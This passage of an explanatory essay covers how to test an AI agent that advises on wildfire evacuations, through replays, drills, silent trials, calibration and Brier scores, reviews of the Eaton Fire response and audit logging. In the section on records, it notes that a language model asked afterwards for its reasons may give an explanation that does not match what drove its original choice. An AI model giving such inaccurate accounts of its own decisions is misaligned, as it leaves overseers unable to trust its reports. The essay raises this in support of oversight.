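In a replay, engineers feed the agent the data from a past emergency in the order in which officials received it, then record what the agent would have done. They have to use the time each item reached officials, which may be much later than the time an instrument recorded it. During the Eaton Fire, for example, a weather station recorded the wind shift above Altadena at 11:20 p.m., but Citygate Associates note that commanders did not have these data that night. If a replay gave the agent the data at 11:20, it would seem to have better judgement than the commanders only because it had information they lacked.

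Engineers can estimate the value of a new data source by adding the missing data in a separate replay. *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) lists two such sources. The department now uses FireGuard, the National Guard's satellite maps, and is testing a satellite service from OroraTech that is meant to track embers as well. The FireGuard maps show the fire moving west across the slopes between 9:08 and 9:52 p.m. By replaying the fire with each map delivered after a realistic delay, engineers could estimate how much earlier an agent would have recommended an evacuation order.

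A language model's training data may include how a famous disaster ended. A model trained on accounts of what happened in Altadena might order the west side to leave only because of those accounts. Testers should use events that happened after the model's training, or change the names, dates and map, much as Dormady and colleagues disguised Hurricane Rita.

Replays must also include nights when a fire looked threatening and then died out, so that testers can count false alarms. Good records are scarce even for disasters. California's emergency office has completed only six of the more than 100 after-action reports it has owed since 2017, according to LAist. If the agent's choices in replay would have led to more deaths than a simple written trigger, the county should use the trigger instead of the agent.

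A drill tests the agent together with the people who will use it. Organisers stage a mock emergency and time each step. The orders for western Altadena came 67 minutes after the radio report, and about 42 of those minutes passed before the list of zones reached the county's emergency centre. An agent that only wrote alerts could have shortened the last 25 minutes, but an agent would have had to help choose the zones to shorten the first 42.

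Some drills should include deliberate faults, such as a dead sensor link or a recommendation to evacuate the wrong zone. The earlier calculation of when approval saves lives assumed that reviewers stop 70% of wrong orders. If they stop only 30% in drills, the county should halt and redesign the review. It should also halt if orders go out too late to follow, or if the agent fails and nobody notices.

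The agent can then run silently during real emergencies, receiving live data and recording recommendations that the officials in charge do not see. This exposes late data and outages that cleaned replay files can hide, and it lets testers compare the agent's recommendations with the officials' decisions in the same emergency. Silent running cannot show how officials will respond to the advice once they see it.

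A silent trial needs an exception for cases where the agent puts the danger well above the threshold in an area that nobody has warned. A supervisor outside the command post should then check the evidence and pass it on if it is credible, because withholding it to avoid affecting the comparison could kill people. The trial should stop if engineers cannot find and fix the reason the agent missed a danger that officials caught, or if the agent is out of service for longer than the plan allows.

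An agent that passes can receive authority in steps. It might begin by showing its advice to officials, then warn the zones next to a fire unless someone blocks the warning, and later issue orders when there is no time for approval. It should return to the previous step if it misses a danger that its data should have revealed, alerts the wrong area or leaves a gap in its records. Each new software version should go through replay again, since Han and colleagues found that a newer model can choose exits less reliably than its predecessor.

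### Measuring the agent's probabilities

An agent is calibrated if events to which it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. If it gives a 10% chance of danger on 200 separate occasions, about 20 of them should turn out to be dangerous, though chance alone could easily produce anything from 12 to 28. If 35 do, the agent is underestimating the danger.

Calibration alone is not enough. In the town with the 3% threshold, 19 of every 1,000 occasions are dangerous. An agent that estimated a 1.9% chance of danger every time would be perfectly calibrated, but it would never order an evacuation.

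The Brier score also rewards an agent for telling dangerous occasions from safe ones. For each occasion, testers subtract the outcome (1 if the danger came, 0 if it did not) from the agent's probability and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Suppose an agent gives these probabilities on five evenings:

| Probability | Danger came? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
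| 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| 10% | No | 0.01 |
| 40% | No | 0.16 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.215, so the score is 0.043. An agent that gave 20% every evening would score 0.16.

Relative value measures what the forecasts are worth to a particular user. It compares the deaths that follow from using the agent with the deaths from the best fixed choice, which is either always evacuating or never doing so:

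relative value = (deaths from the best fixed choice − deaths with the agent) ÷ (deaths from the best fixed choice − deaths with perfect forecasts)

Over the town's 1,000 occasions, never evacuating would lead to 190 deaths. Perfect forecasts would reduce this to 5.7, all from the 19 necessary evacuations. An agent with correct probabilities would reduce it to 100. The agent therefore prevents 90 of the 184.3 deaths that perfect forecasts would prevent, which gives it a relative value of 49%. An agent with a negative relative value is worse than having no forecasts.

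The true probability of danger was 0.5% on 800 occasions, 5% on 180 and 30% on 20. The table shows what happens if an agent gets only the middle group wrong, or gives the same probability every time. The last column is for a care home that faces the same dangers but has an evacuation threshold of 10%, because moving its residents is risky.

| Agent's probabilities | Brier score | Deaths in the town | Relative value for the town | Relative value for the care home |
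|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.0167 | 100 | 49% | 23% |
| 2% where the truth is 5% | 0.0169 | 136 | 29% | 23% |
| 15% where the truth is 5% | 0.0185 | 100 | 49% | −29% |
| 1.9% every time | 0.0186 | 190 | 0% | 0% |

Giving a probability of 2% instead of 5% hardly changes the Brier score, but it leads to 36 more deaths in the town because 2% is below the town's 3% threshold. Giving 15% makes the score much worse but does the town no harm, although the care home would move its residents on 180 occasions when they should have stayed. Testers should therefore calculate relative value separately for each group that will rely on the agent, then use calibration to find which probabilities need correcting.

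### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent has faced 30 emergencies and missed none. If its true miss rate were 10%, the chance of no misses in 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 10%. With one miss in 30, that limit rises to about 15%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 emergencies without a miss.

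Few counties will have 300 emergencies during a system's lifetime. Counties can pool their records, but 30 evacuation orders during one windstorm are not 30 independent tests, and success with slow grass fires is weak evidence that a system can handle a fire driven by a gale.

Comparing the agent with officials is just as hard. If they disagree in only five of the 30 emergencies and the agent is right in four of those, chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 19% of the time.

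In the town, an agent that got through 30 dangers without missing one would probably be ordering too many evacuations. Even an agent with correct probabilities and the right threshold misses about four dangers in 19, because each of those looks too unlikely to justify moving everyone. Its chance of getting through 30 dangers without a miss is less than one in 1,000.

Simulation can make up for the small number of real emergencies. Engineers can run 10,000 simulated fires overnight, including ones worse than any on record, and cut off sensors or road data partway through each. A failure in simulation is useful because engineers can then look for the same fault in the real system.

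Success in simulation is weaker evidence, since every run shares the simulator's mistakes. Citygate Associates explain that the software that fire analysts use to predict a wildfire's spread works only across vegetation, not among buildings, and needs regular sightings of the real fire to correct it. An agent tested on such software would never meet a fire that spreads from house to house, as the one in Altadena did. If one real emergency in ten involved that kind of spread and the agent missed half of them, its real miss rate would be at least 5%, even if it had missed none of 10,000 simulated fires. Before relying on a simulator, engineers should check whether it can reproduce real fires that they did not use to build it.

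### Good decisions that end badly

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what people could have known when they made it. In the town, evacuating is right when there is a 5% chance that the fire will come, although 19 out of 20 such evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary. Keeping people at home is right when the chance is 1%, even if the fire then comes and kills ten of them. An official who keeps people at home when the chance is 20% has made a bad decision, but four times out of five the fire doesn't come and nobody investigates the decision.

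A bad result is still some evidence of a bad agent. Suppose a good agent misses 5% of dangers and a poor one misses 20%, and testers think there is a 10% chance that their agent is poor. One miss raises that chance to 31%. This is a good reason to investigate but not enough to condemn the agent.

Reviewers can make the opposite mistake and excuse a decision because nobody in charge knew of the danger. People who never look for information can always use this excuse, so reviewers should also ask what information the decision-makers could have sought and whether they combined the reports they already had.

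### Competing reviews of the Eaton Fire

Several reviews have examined why western Altadena did not receive evacuation orders until 3:25 a.m. In its September 2025 review, McChrystal Group found Los Angeles County's policies outdated and contradictory. The county's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* states that the purpose of such a review is "not to investigate or assign blame".

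One passage nevertheless raised the question of blame. According to Los Angeles County's extract from the review, firefighters in the field recalled that shortly before midnight they suggested the command post issue evacuation orders for the foothills of Altadena and as far west as La Cañada. Staff at the command post did not recall this. If the firefighters were right, commanders had heard the suggestion more than three hours before the orders went out.

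The fire department then commissioned Citygate Associates to investigate, and the firm obtained text messages from the night. At 11:24 p.m. the operations chief in the field called the incident commander and they talked for six minutes. Right after the call, the chief texted two zone numbers and "Add those zones", followed by "All along the foothill". Both zones were in Sierra Madre, to the east, and the county had already ordered their evacuation at 11:08. Citygate could not verify that anyone had suggested wider orders, and concluded in May 2026 that commanders had not failed to request orders for the west side sooner.

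McChrystal Group amended its *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) the same month. The new paragraph keeps the firefighters' recollection but adds that the texts "do not confirm" a discussion of Altadena or La Cañada. McChrystal Group did not change its findings or recommendations. The fire department went further and announced that a text had "confirmed" that the conversation was about Sierra Madre, not Altadena.

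The texts do not support that much certainty, because they are not a record of the call. Suppose a reviewer first thought it 60% likely that the call had covered Altadena. The texts would almost certainly mention only Sierra Madre if the call had not covered Altadena, but there might be a 50% chance of that even if it had. The texts then lower the reviewer's estimate to about 43%. Citygate Associates add that the operations chief would have followed up an unanswered request, and they found no sign of a follow-up in later calls and texts. That lowers the estimate further, but it relies on an assumption about what a very busy person would have done.

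Many residents rejected the verdict. The Los Angeles Times' *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026) quotes the group Altadena for Accountability, which called the investigation "deflection without accountability". Zaire Calvin, whose sister died in the fire, told LAist that it felt like another "slap in the face". The Los Angeles Times also found that two western zones did not receive orders until 5:43 a.m., half an hour after the main front crossed Lake Avenue, and that Citygate Associates overlooked the delay. Citygate's detailed tables of events end at 5:01. California's attorney general opened a civil rights investigation into the fire response in February 2026.

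Citygate Associates makes a reasonable case that commanders did not knowingly hold back an order. Its claim that nobody could have ordered the evacuation sooner is less persuasive. Citygate judged commanders by what they "could have reasonably" known, but firefighters and deputies had been reporting fires west of Lake Avenue since before midnight. Between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m., crews were dealing with about 30 building fires, and the operations chief received a new request roughly every two minutes. While finding an engine for each fire, the chief would have had little time to notice that the fires were moving west.

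Art Botterell, a former state emergency official, told the Los Angeles Times that blaming poor intelligence is a traditional deflection. Citygate Associates' own recommendation partly supports this criticism. Citygate wants a specialist at dangerous fires who only gathers intelligence and advises the commander on whether the strategy is working. An agent could do part of that job by combining reports as they arrive, as in the earlier example where three reports raised the estimated danger to 8%.

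The Fire Safety Research Institute, which the state's governor had asked to examine the January 2025 fires, took a broader view in its final report, published in October 2026. Becker (2026), in *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds*, describes weaknesses across a system not designed for such fires. *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response to Jan 2025* (2026) presents the same report as confirming key failures by city and county agencies. Both descriptions can be accurate, because many failures can contribute to a disaster without any single one explaining it.

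In December 2026, California's state auditor examined when alerts reached people. One zone in the Eaton Fire received no wireless alert for its evacuation order, according to *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026). Nine groups of zones received wireless alerts only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived, and all 19 deaths occurred in those groups.

A fire moving at 2 km an hour covers half a mile in 24 minutes, so these alerts left people little time to escape. But the late alerts may not have caused the deaths. A faster fire leaves officials less time to send an alert and residents less time to escape, so late alerts and deaths would tend to occur in the same places anyway.

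### What an agent should record

The reviewers had to reconstruct the night from memories, phone screenshots and incomplete files. Becker reports that some agencies did not give the Fire Safety Research Institute complete information and that sparse operational records limited parts of its analysis. At the command post, the emergency office's representative worked from a handwritten list of orders and texted a photograph of it. The written accounts also differ, with McChrystal Group putting the disputed call at 11:23 p.m. and Citygate Associates at 11:24. Citygate Associates count 13 Altadena zones in the 3:25 orders, but their table lists 12 in Altadena and one in La Cañada.

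An agent can write its record as it works. An entry for western Altadena might have looked like this, using the invented town's figures for expected deaths:

| Item | Entry at 12:55 a.m. |
|---|---|
| **Belief** | 8% chance that the fire is spreading into the area |
| **Evidence** | Reports of fire at 11:49, 12:35 and 12:55; no view of the slopes above |
| **Threshold** | 3%, which the county approved last June |
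| **Options** | Order now: 0.3 expected deaths. No order: 0.8. Drone: cannot fly |
| **Recommendation** | Order the area to evacuate |
| **Who knew** | Commander received it at 12:56 and opened it at 12:58 |
| **Decision** | Commander declined at 12:59, believing that fallen power lines had caused all three fires |

With this entry, a reviewer could ask whether 8% was a fair estimate, whether 3% was the right threshold, and whether the commander had good reason to disagree. If the commander had never opened the message, the reviewer would investigate the command post's workload instead.

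The agent should also record decisions to do nothing. According to Los Angeles County's extract, the emergency office received no instructions to send alerts between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m., because the fire department believed that every area at risk already had a warning or an order. Regular entries during those 108 minutes would have shown either how likely commanders thought the fire was to reach the west side or that nobody had considered it.

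The record should also include conversations. An agent cannot log a phone call it does not hear, so whoever asks for an evacuation by phone should also send the zone numbers in writing, and the recipient should confirm them. For a language-model agent, the record must include the exact instructions, data, tool results and model version, because a model asked later for its reasons produces a new explanation, which may not match what led to the original choice.

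All the systems should use the same clock, and nobody should be able to alter a log entry, only add a dated correction. An outside body, such as the state auditor, should hold a copy so that residents do not have to rely on the agency under review for the evidence. Engineers can use the same logs for replays, including those from the many nights when the right decision was not to evacuate.
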